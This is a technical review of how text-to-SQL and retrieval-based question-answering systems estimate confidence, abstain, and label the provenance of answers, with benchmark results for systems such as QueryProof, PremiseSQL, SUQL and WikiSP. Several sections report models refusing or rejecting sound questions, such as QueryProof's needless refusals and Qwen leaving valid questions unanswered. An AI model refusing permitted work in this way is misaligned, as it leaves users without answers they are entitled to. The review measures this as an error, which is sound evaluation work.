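In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) examined a more elaborate score that their company designed for its own product. The score combines agreement among five samples with checks on tables, joins, the numbers in the text and unsupported claims. Depending on the score, the product shows the answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it. With GPT-5.1 answering questions from BIRD, the product withheld 44% of wrong answers but also 36% of right ones.

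Most of the useful information came from agreement. Venkat and Anjali measured how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The full score reached 0.62, while agreement alone reached 0.72. The full score did worse mainly because its check for unsupported claims marked down right answers for loose remarks around them. One such answer claimed that a superpower "appears frequently in the dataset" on the basis of a single count.

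They then fixed a simpler rule in advance and tried it on Spider. It shows an answer without a warning if at least four of the five samples agree and no check objects, and withholds it if two or fewer agree or a serious check fails. Of 983 answers, 910 were right and 73 wrong. The published percentages imply these counts, and the last column gives the penalty above which withholding the answers raises the TrustSQL score:

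| Rule | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Withholding pays if c exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | 446 | 40 | 11.2 |
| Agreement with checks | 80 | 26 | 3.1 |
| Agreement alone | 34 | 26 | 1.3 |

The two simpler rules withheld far fewer right answers, but both still let through 47 of the 73 wrong ones, some with a warning. Under all three rules, most of the withheld answers were right. Adding checks to the agreement rule withheld 46 more right answers and no more wrong ones, although the checks did attach warnings to others.

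GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and people checked only ten of its grades. Empty results were almost always wrong on the BIRD benchmark, but 73% of them were right on the Spider benchmark, so withholding them could help on one database and do harm on another.

Venkat and Anjali also give an example of an error that agreement can't detect. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The obvious query counts the rows with that state in the location column and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the first part of each site's code. Every sampled query would probably use the location column, since nothing in the schema shows that it is no longer filled in.

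### Choosing the threshold

A confidence of 0.82 doesn't mean that the answer has an 82% chance of being right, so the system needs a sensible cut-off. Conformal methods set one using questions whose answers someone has already marked right or wrong. Let $n$ be the number of marked questions, and let $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ be the share of them that the system would answer wrongly if it answered only when its confidence was at least $\lambda$. For a target risk $\alpha$, the method picks the lowest $\lambda$ for which

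$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 marked questions and a target of 10%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. The software starts at a cut-off of 1, where the system answers the fewest questions, and lowers it as long as the system gives no more than nine wrong answers. If the system gives more than nine even at a cut-off of 1, it declines every question.

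This guarantees that, for new questions of the same kind, the chance that the system returns a wrong answer is at most 10% on average. That chance is calculated over all questions, including those the system declines. If it answers only 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, it meets the target even though one in five of the answers people see is wrong. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions, for instance after the health authority adds a new table.

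### Who marked the answers

The guarantee depends on how accurately queries are marked. Benchmarks usually mark a query by running it on one database, so some wrong queries pass by accident, as the clinic query does. Relying on one database's results also distorts the confidence score, because software that groups queries by result puts the clinic query with the correct one and overstates the agreement.

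*Certified Against Which Oracle?* measured the effect on 508 questions with four models that specialise in SQL. It set each model's cut-off for a 10% risk using marks from the original databases, then measured the risk again using stricter marks from many databases with different contents. For two of the models, two SQL experts also marked the answers without seeing either set of automatic marks.

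| Share of questions answered wrongly, according to | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One database per schema | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Many databases per schema | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

(The first two rows are averages over three runs, and the experts marked one run.) By the experts' standard, the real risk was about twice the guaranteed level. The stricter marks don't solve the problem, since they are too lenient for one model and too harsh for the other. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that passed on every database and accepted about 63% of those that failed. Part of the reason is flawed reference queries, which affect about one question in six by the study's estimate.

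The choice of marks can also favour a particular confidence score. When the same databases were used to group the samples and mark the answers, every agreement score looked better than under the other set of marks. An organisation that wants a trustworthy cut-off therefore needs people who know its data to mark answers to a few hundred of its own questions. This is expensive, but it also produces the test set needed to choose a system.

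### Rules and confidence together

Some systems combine fixed rules with a confidence score. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes one called QueryProof, which relies on a written list of business definitions. If a word such as "revenue" matches two defined measures, QueryProof asks which one the user means. If the database has nothing that matches the request, QueryProof declines to answer. Otherwise, a small language model writes the SQL, and code checks both the query and its result. QueryProof then uses a confidence score to decide whether to return the answer, withhold it or try a larger model.

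On a test of 80 questions about invented companies, QueryProof handled 43 correctly:

| Questions | Handled correctly | Handled wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 with an answer | 24 right answers | 12 needless refusals, 4 needless requests for clarification |
| 40 that needed a clarification or a refusal | 19 | 13 answered anyway, 8 without the clarification they needed |

Lee reports no silent wrong answers, meaning that no question with an answer received a wrong number. But a user who gets a number for an unanswerable question is no better off than one who gets a wrong number, and 9 of the 13 questions in the second row were unanswerable. The other four were ambiguous, and QueryProof chose a meaning without asking. With a penalty of 10 points each, the 13 answers would lose 130 points, far more than the 43 points QueryProof would earn for everything it handled correctly.

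QueryProof gave no wrong answers to answerable questions partly because of its confidence score. The published rates imply that without the score it would have returned 26 right answers and two wrong ones, so the score removed both wrong answers and two right ones. It gave no useful warning about the other 13, because Lee had fitted it only to questions that had an answer.

A model more than four times as large, working without the rules or definitions, handled only 24 of the 80 questions correctly. The two systems did equally well on ordinary questions, and the gap came mostly from questions that called for something other than an answer. But the evidence is fragile. Lee designed the databases, the rules and the test, and found before the final run that five phrases in QueryProof's word list could only have come from the test questions. Removing them doesn't undo their influence on earlier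 design choices. The test also draws on just ten families of similar questions, and when Lee allowed for that, the difference between the systems could have been due to chance.

### Can a model recognise a faulty question?

Instead of writing rules, a designer could ask the model to refuse questions that don't make sense. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by writing one flawed version for each of 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD, for example by leaving out a condition, adding a contradiction or asking for information the database lacks. One flawed question refers to the "person with id 5" when the database has no "person" category, and a model may assume that it means an actor.

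Sixteen models received both versions under three sets of instructions. The first just asked for SQL, the second said that the question might contain an error, and the third said that it did, which was false for the originals. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Flaws found, no warning | Flaws found, "may contain an error" | Originals accepted as valid | Flaws found, "contains an error" | Originals accepted as valid |
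| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 67% | 87% | 85% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42% | 72% | 91% | 93% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 71% | 99% | 92% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25% | 63% | 84% | 93% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 72% | 67% | 97% | 0.5% |

Without a warning, even the best model missed half of the flaws. When told that a flaw existed, models found nearly all of them but also rejected many sound questions. The gain therefore came largely from accepting the prompt's claim rather than from reading the question more carefully. It would not be sensible to give that instruction with every question.

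The milder warning is a realistic option, but the number of sound questions left without a query depends heavily on the model. If 10 of 100 questions were flawed, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B would each find about seven of them at the rates above. Gemini would write a query for nearly all of the 90 sound questions, whereas Qwen would leave about 24 without one. Gemini may have had a small advantage because an earlier Gemini model helped check the flawed questions. Some of the original questions may also be unsound, since many of BIRD's questions are ambiguous or have faulty reference answers.

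Designers can also train a model to decline. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, created training examples from valid questions at the car maker Li Auto. They removed a column from the schema and taught the model to refuse questions that needed it. They also replaced "Inner Mongolia" with "northern province" and taught the model to ask which one. The trained model averaged 91.5% on their own benchmark, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the benchmark's questions came from the same process as the training examples, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle gaps its designers hadn't thought of.

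### Whether the retrieved evidence is enough

A system that answers from retrieved evidence faces an additional question: does it have enough evidence to answer at all? Evidence is sufficient if the missing data couldn't change the answer. Let $E$ be the retrieved rows and $a(D)$ the right answer if the full table is $D$. Then $E$ is sufficient if

$$a(D) = a(D') \quad \text{for all possible tables } D \text{ and } D' \text{ that contain } E$$

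Alder's row is enough to answer a question about Alder's visits, as long as each site has only one row. The rows for Alder and Birch aren't enough to answer a question about the average in the North, because another northern site could change it. Even all four northern rows are enough only if something establishes that there are no others. A model can judge the first case by reading the row, but in the other two it needs information that isn't in the rows.

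Belardinelli and colleagues found that models often draw the wrong conclusion from a missing fact, even when the prompt states which records are complete. Rows retrieved by a similarity search normally come with no such statement.

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model to answer only from the evidence and to decline if the evidence doesn't contain the answer. This can work when the retriever finds nothing relevant. In Canedo's experiment, a similar instruction largely stopped models from giving right answers from memory, although the score doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. But the instruction helps little when the evidence is partial, because two accurate rows about the North look like enough to calculate an average.

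Agreement among samples misses the same kind of error. If the model reads the rows for Alder and Birch five times, it will probably report 120 each time, and the system will count this as full confidence. Agreement measures how consistently the model reads the evidence, but here the error happened during retrieval. A more informative test would change the evidence between samples. With a limit of two rows the model reports 120, and with a limit of four it reports 100, so the answer depends on how much the system retrieved. Stable answers would be reassuring but not conclusive, since every search might miss the same site.

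Checks on the numbers don't carry over well either. The check in Venkat and Anjali's score looks for each number from the answer among the values that the database returned. That suits a system in which the database calculates the average. If the model calculates it from retrieved rows, the check flags an incorrect 120 but also a correct 100, because the correct average may not appear in the rows or equal their count.

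A conformal cut-off can account for retrieval errors if people check the final answers against the full data. If they check them only against the retrieved rows, a wrong answer such as 120 counts as right when it matches those rows, and the guarantee covers faithful reading rather than correct answers. Even with accurate checking, the method can only raise the cut-off until few enough wrong answers remain. If the system is as confident with incomplete evidence as with complete evidence, it will have to decline many questions it could have answered correctly.

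## Systems that combine queries and evidence

A system that has retrieved only some of the northern rows can run a query to fetch the rest, or let the database calculate the average, instead of giving a wrong average or no answer. Many current systems mix querying with reading retrieved evidence. How far to trust the result depends on which steps the database performs, because those are the steps a reader can repeat exactly.

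| Combination | What produces the value | What a reader can rerun | Typical silent error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval helps a model write the query | Database | The whole calculation | Wrong table or relation |
| A query selects evidence, and a model answers from it | Model | The selection of rows | Misreading, bad arithmetic, answer from memory |
| A model judges text inside a query | Database, using the model's judgements | Everything after the judgements | Misjudged text |
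| A query first, then a labelled guess | Database or model | Queried answers only | Wrong query that returns something |
| An agent chooses at each step | Depends on the question | Whatever its log records | A last step done by the model |

### Retrieval that helps write the query

Using retrieval to help write a query involves the fewest compromises. A similarity search finds likely tables, relations or sample values, a model uses them to write a query, and the database computes the answer from all the data. A poor search can still lead to the wrong query, but it can't drop a row from an average.

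In DBRAG, the retrieved rows only help a model choose tables. On Spider, Ampofo and colleagues found that the five chosen tables included 95.8% of the tables a question needed, compared with 83.7% when the model saw only table and column names. Random rows worked almost as well, at 94.9%. Answering the questions was harder than choosing tables, and the final result exactly matched the reference for 44.9% of questions on Spider, 47.8% on a geography database and 84.9% on a flight database. This strict measure counts a different row order as a failure, and the model was the long-obsolete GPT-3.5 Turbo.

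*OpenTableRAG* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions using a financial data platform with 578 tables, half of them with more than 150,000 rows. The platform forbids exporting whole tables, so the system searches table and column names to find 15 candidate tables. A model then queries each candidate separately, and a final call to the model picks one of the answers. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the system answered 78.3% of 140 questions from real users correctly. When the researchers supplied the right table, it answered 96.9% correctly. The model could nearly always write the query, and most failures came from the search, which found a suitable table for only 80% of the questions.

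Accuracy also depends on how a system chooses among candidate answers, and it fell to 36.0% when software picked the answer whose SQL most resembled the question. Anyone can rerun the chosen query, but that won't show whether the system should have chosen an answer from another table. In one example, a model looks for Apple's share price in the wrong table, finds nothing and answers "No data available", even though the price is elsewhere in the database.

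MARS, which Srivastava, Vollmers and colleagues (2026) built for Wikidata, retrieves patterns instead of whole facts. Given the question "When was the creator of Saturday Night Live born?", it finds that the show has a "creator" relation, with a few sample values. The model then either requests relations one step further on or writes the SPARQL query. On the QALD-10 benchmark's training questions, MARS scored 67.9 out of 100 in F1, compared with 52.3 when the same model wrote SPARQL directly from the same linked entities and relations. On the English test questions, MARS scored 66.3.

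Some of MARS's errors come from a setting that limits every result to 1,000 items. When asked for all Czech films, it returned 1,000, while the reference lists 8,376. Incomplete lists are the typical failure of retrieval, but here the limit on the query caused one. With a note reading "first 1,000 results", users could at least see that the list was incomplete.

### A query that only selects the evidence

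When a query selects the rows and a model writes the answer from them, a reader can rerun the query to check that the model received the right rows. But the model still produces the final value, so the reader has to check separately that it read the rows and did the arithmetic correctly. In the comparison on investment funds, a system of this type did much better than a similarity search, mainly on lists.

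Biswal, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Text2SQL is Not Enough*, tested this design on questions that a database can't answer alone. They changed 80 BIRD questions so that each needed outside knowledge or a judgement about text, for example by asking only about schools in Silicon Valley. They scored the 60 questions with definite answers:

| Method, all with Llama 3.1 70B | Exactly right |
| --- | --- |
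| A model writes SQL and the database answers | 17% |
| A query selects rows and a model answers | 13% |
| A similarity search selects ten rows and a model answers | 0% |
| A hand-written program in which a model judges text | 55% |

Selecting rows with a query did no better than plain SQL, partly because some queries returned more rows than fit in the model's input. On one of the unscored questions, about races at the Sepang circuit, the model's answer was that its data had no specific information, followed by the circuit's years as a Grand Prix host, attributed to "general knowledge". The years matched the database, but a reader couldn't have confirmed them from the rows the model received.

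### A model inside the query

The hand-written programs in the last row follow a scheme that Biswal and colleagues call table-augmented generation, or TAG. A model writes a query, the database runs it, and a model writes the answer from the result. The query may also call a model. For the Silicon Valley question, the program uses a model to judge each city in the table, keeps the schools in the cities that pass, and sorts them with ordinary software, so the model does no arithmetic.

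These results don't fully support Dave and colleagues' conclusion that TAG "substantially improves robustness on complex analytical queries", because people who knew the schema wrote a program for each question. The test therefore skipped the step of translating questions into queries, where generated queries often go wrong. Even so, 45% of the answers failed, and the model's judgements are the most likely cause.

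*SUQL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has a model write the whole query. Its language adds two functions to SQL: `ANSWER`, which answers a question from a piece of text, and `SUMMARY`, which condenses the text. A query can then select restaurants whose category is Italian and whose reviews describe a romantic atmosphere. The reply also includes what the system searched for, so that the user can notice a mistranslated question.

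Asking a model about every review would be slow, so SUQL first applies ordinary filters, then uses a similarity search to find promising reviews, has a model check those, and stops once it has enough results. The check is necessary because the similarity search can match a review saying "the parking is hard" to a request for easy parking.

On 100 questions about 1,828 restaurants, 93.8% of the restaurants SUQL returned met every requirement, compared with 57.0% for a similarity search that returned one restaurant per question. SUQL returned nothing for 21 questions, although 14 of them had an answer. It also returned at most three restaurants per question, and the 93.8% doesn't account for any other matches it missed. Those omissions matter little to someone choosing where to eat, but computing an average requires every matching row.

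*Weaver* (Khoja, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) alternates between SQL steps and model steps and stores the table each step produces. To find which country had the most drivers in a race, it has a model add a country to each driver's row, then counts the rows in SQL. The count is exact, but the countries come from the model's memory.

On 510 questions that needed both kinds of step, Weaver with GPT-4o scored 70.7%, while GPT-4o reading the tables directly scored 66.4%. With a DeepSeek model, Weaver scored 73.0% and direct reading scored 76.4%. The stored tables may matter more than these small differences in accuracy, because a reader can check the added column for mistakes.

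A wrong plan can reach the right answer by accident, as the clinic query does, so Khoja and colleagues go too far when they say that Weaver gives correct answers only "when the underlying plan is sound". Weaver's error handling is also risky, because when a step fails, it continues from the last table it produced successfully. If the step that removes the southern sites failed, the user would get an answer about all sites instead of an error message.

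### A mixed question, step by step

Suppose the health authority also collects reviews, and someone asks for the average number of visits at sites whose reviews mention long waits.

| site | review |
| --- | --- |
| Alder | Sat there two hours past my appointment. |
| Birch | Friendly staff, seen on time. |
| Cedar | The queue went out of the door. |
| Dale | No long wait, for once. |
| Elm | It took three months to get an appointment. |
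| Fern | Clean and well run. |

Plain SQL that searches for the words "long wait" finds only Dale, whose review says the opposite, and returns 60. A query in the style of SUQL puts the question to a model instead:

```sql
SELECT AVG(visits)
FROM sites
WHERE site IN (
  SELECT site FROM reviews
  WHERE ANSWER(review, 'Does this mention a long wait?') = 'Yes');
```

If the model accepts Alder, Cedar and Elm, the database averages the two recorded figures, 140 and 200, and returns 170.

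| Step | Performed by | Can a reader recompute it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the query | Model | No, but they can read it |
| Pick the reviews that mention a long wait | Model | No, but they can read the reviews and judge for themselves |
| Find those sites in the table | Database | Yes |
| Leave out Cedar, which has no figure | Database | Yes |
| Average 140 and 200 | Database | Yes |
| Phrase the answer | Model | No, but they can compare it with 170 |

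Elm is a borderline case, because three months' delay in getting an appointment is a different kind of wait from two hours in a waiting room. Without Elm, the average is 140. The annotations that Amsterdamer and colleagues devised for totals can express this dependence if each variable stands for a judgement by the model. With $a$ for "Alder's review mentions a long wait" and $e$ for the same judgement about Elm, the total is

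$$a \otimes 140 + e \otimes 200$$

and the count is $a \otimes 1 + e \otimes 1$. Setting $e$ to zero gives 140 over one site, so a reader can change the judgement without asking the model again.

Shortcuts can do more harm here than in a restaurant search. If the similarity search passes on only the reviews of Alder and Dale, the model correctly rejects Dale and the database returns 140, but the result doesn't show that the model never saw Elm's review.

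With many sites, even a fairly accurate model can select a poor set. Suppose 1,000 sites have one review each, and 100 of those reviews mention long waits. A model that correctly judges 95% of the reviews that mention long waits and 95% of those that don't will select 95 of the 100 matching sites but also 45 of the other 900, so nearly a third of the selected sites don't belong there. The database will then correctly calculate average visits for the selected sites, including those 45.

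### WikiSP and its labelled guesses

Another way to combine the methods is to use the model's own knowledge only when a query fails, and to say so. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, did this early on with a system called WikiSP:

1. An entity linker, a program that matches names to database entries, looks for the question's entities in Wikidata.
2. A small language model, LLaMA 7B with extra training, writes a SPARQL query. It uses readable names for relations in place of numbers such as P915.
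3. Wikidata runs the query, and the system shows the result in the context of that query.
4. If the result is empty, GPT-3 answers instead, and the reply begins "GPT-3 guesses that". Users can also get the guess by giving a queried answer a thumbs-down.

The test questions came from WebQuestions, adapted to Wikidata. On the 454 questions set aside for development, the results were:

| Outcome | GPT-3 alone | WikiSP with GPT-3 |
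| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, from a query | – | 75.6% |
| Right, from GPT-3 | 66.4% | 15.2% |
| Incomplete, from GPT-3 | 26.5% | 5.5% |
| Wrong, from GPT-3 | 7.1% | 3.7% |

The biggest improvement was in completeness. For example, GPT-3 alone listed Barack Obama's degree in political science but omitted his law degree. On the separate test set, queries answered 65.5% of questions correctly, but Xu and colleagues don't report how accurate the guesses were on that set.

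The guesses are less reliable than the drop in wrong guesses from 7.1% to 3.7% of all questions suggests. GPT-3 was guessing on only 24.4% of the questions, so about 15% of its guesses were wrong, twice its error rate on the full set. The questions that the query writer failed on were evidently harder for GPT-3 too, so it is fair to warn users by labeling these answers as guesses.

Xu and colleagues also examined the 111 questions that the queries got wrong. Entity linking caused 35.1% of the failures, for instance when a fictional character has separate entries for the book and the film. The wrong relation caused 17.1%. When asked what Martin Luther King Jr. did in his life, the model looked up his occupation, whereas the reference uses the movement he belonged to. In 5.4% the query lacked a restriction, so a list of countries around Egypt included things that aren't countries. Another 18.0%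 were counted as failures, but were either reasonable alternative answers or reasonable queries for which Wikidata had no data.

### Verifiable, but not verified

Xu and colleagues call the queried answers "verifiable" and write that users can have "full confidence" in them. But the 75.6% was measured against reference answers, which a user doesn't have. In the table above, GPT-3 takes over on exactly the questions the query got wrong. In actual use, it takes over only if the result is empty or the user objects. The query for King's occupation probably returns something, and the system would present it the same way as a right answer.

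The number of wrong answers that users would see this way depends on two rates that the study doesn't report. Let $f$ be the share of questions where the query is wrong, $r$ the share of those queries that return something anyway, and $d$ the share of the resulting answers that users reject. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer with no warning is then

$$f \times r \times (1-d)$$

WikiSP's $f$ was 0.244. Suppose that half of the wrong queries return something and that users reject a fifth of those results, which is about the rate at which NaLIR's users noticed failures when there were no confirmation steps. Nearly 10% of all questions would then get an unlabelled wrong answer, or about one in nine of the answers that appear as query results. The true figure could be much higher or lower, and some of the "wrong" answers would be acceptable alternatives.

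Displaying the query's terms helps with some of these errors. In one example, a query about the film *A Bronx Tale* uses "filming location" instead of "narrative location", which is where the story is set. The user notices and asks for the guess. A wrong entity is harder to notice because its name may look right. "Lincoln" could be the president, a car brand or one of many cities. Entity linking was the largest cause of failure, so the display should show a short description beside each entity's name.

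The fallback also matters more on harder questions. On the 50 test questions of QALD-7, an earlier benchmark in the same series as QALD-10, queries answered 38% correctly. GPT-3 guessed at the rest. Its guesses were correct for 34% of all questions, incomplete for 16% and wrong for 12%. A system limited to approved query templates would decline to answer instead of guessing.

### Agents that choose at each step

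An agent decides after each step whether to search, run a query or answer. This flexibility doesn't clearly make it more accurate than a system that follows a fixed sequence of steps. Srivastava and colleagues compared MARS with GRASP, an agent that explores Wikidata with a set of tools, in 14 combinations of benchmark and language. MARS won eight, but two of those wins were on small test sets, one with 23 French questions and the other with 18 Armenian questions. In English, MARS did better on two benchmarks and GRASP on the third.

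The larger difference for trust is that a system like MARS always takes its answer from a query, while an agent may not. OpenTableRAG lets a model run up to 12 rounds of SQL on each table before it writes an answer. If a query times out, Lin and colleagues tell the model to split the calculation into smaller queries. On the `sites` table, the model might query the average for each region separately and get 100 for the North and 145 for the South. If it then averages the two, it reports 122.5 for all sites. The right figure is 118, because the North has three recorded figures and the South has two. Both queries are correct, but the model makes a mistake when it combines their results outside the database.

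Readers can also better judge how much to trust an agent's answer if they see the log of its steps as well as the answer. When given the right table, the open model Qwen3.8-27B got at least one SQL error message on 38% of questions. It nearly always recovered, and it answered 84% of those questions correctly. The published averages imply about 94% accuracy on questions without an error message.

### Labelling answers part by part

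A single label doesn't suit an answer whose claims have different origins, such as this one: "Reviews of Alder, Cedar and Elm mention long waits. Cedar has no recorded visits. The other two sites averaged 170, probably because long waits reflect high demand." A model identified the three sites by reading the reviews, Cedar's lack of recorded visits comes from the table, the average of 170 was calculated over sites that the model picked, and the data doesn't support the explanation.

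Some questions need both a query and retrieved text. *SpectraQuery* (2026), a system for battery research, gets measurements from an SQL database and explanations from published papers, because neither source can supply both. Benchmarks often omit such questions. *SPAGHETTI* (2024), which combines queries with retrieval, improved on the best previous result on the CompMix benchmark by 6.3%, but none of the benchmark's questions require combining information from several sources.

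*Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the checking. The system splits a model-written summary of many rows, such as restaurant reviews, into separate claims. It turns each claim into a query in which a model judges individual reviews and ordinary software does the counting. To check the claim that every branch of a chain has several complaints about service, a model marks the complaints, and software counts them by branch and tests whether each branch has at least two. The system returns its verdict with a minimal set of reviews that justify it. In a small test of 32 claims, it reached an F1 of 0.94 with a strong model. A model also splits the summary and writes the queries, so a mistranslated claim could still pass.

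The parts that rest on a model's reading need a different kind of check. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026), models named the sentences behind answers drawn from long documents. When GPT-4o then read only the sentences it had named, it gave the same answer about 74% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. The paper's system, BLIP, deletes text as long as the model's answer stays the same, and stops when removing any remaining sentence would change it. The reader gets a short passage from which the model is sure to give the same answer.

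"Verifiable" has a narrow meaning here too, because a misreading can be as reproducible as a correct reading. In repeated runs at the most predictable setting, models gave equivalent answers at least 97% of the time. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, the method doesn't suit averages, for much the same reason that witnesses don't suit them. BLIP is suited to checking the judgement that Alder's review mentions a long wait, but checking the figure of 170 requires rerunning the calculation.

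The label on a result also has to cover the earlier steps that led to it. If the system marks the 170 only as "calculated by the database", it hides the model's part in choosing the sites. A better label is "calculated from three sites that a model selected, one of them without a figure". The system can list the reviews underneath and put a checkbox beside each site, so that a reader who disagrees about Elm can untick it and see the average change to 140.
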